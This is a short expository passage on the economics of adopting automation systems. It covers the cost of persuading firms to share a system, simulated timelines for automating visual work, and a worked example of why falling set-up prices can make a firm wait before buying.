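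Sharing a system between firms adds the cost of persuading each one to use it. Svanberg and colleagues cite a 20% success rate for sales attempts in business software. Firms may also refuse to share the data the system needs, and employees may resist it. In the researchers' simulations, firms would automate a large share of visual work within a decade if the market each system could reach grew by 20% a year. At 5% a year, it would take several decades to automate everything that sharing made worthwhile.

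Falling prices can give a firm reason to delay a profitable purchase. Suppose a system costs $1 million to set up and would save a firm $300,000 a year. If it lasts five years, it pays for itself. But if the set-up cost will halve within a year, waiting loses $300,000 in savings and cuts the cost by $500,000, so the firm should wait. The next year, another halving would cut the cost by only $250,000, less than the savings lost by waiting, so the firm should buy. The faster prices fall, the longer it can make sense to wait.
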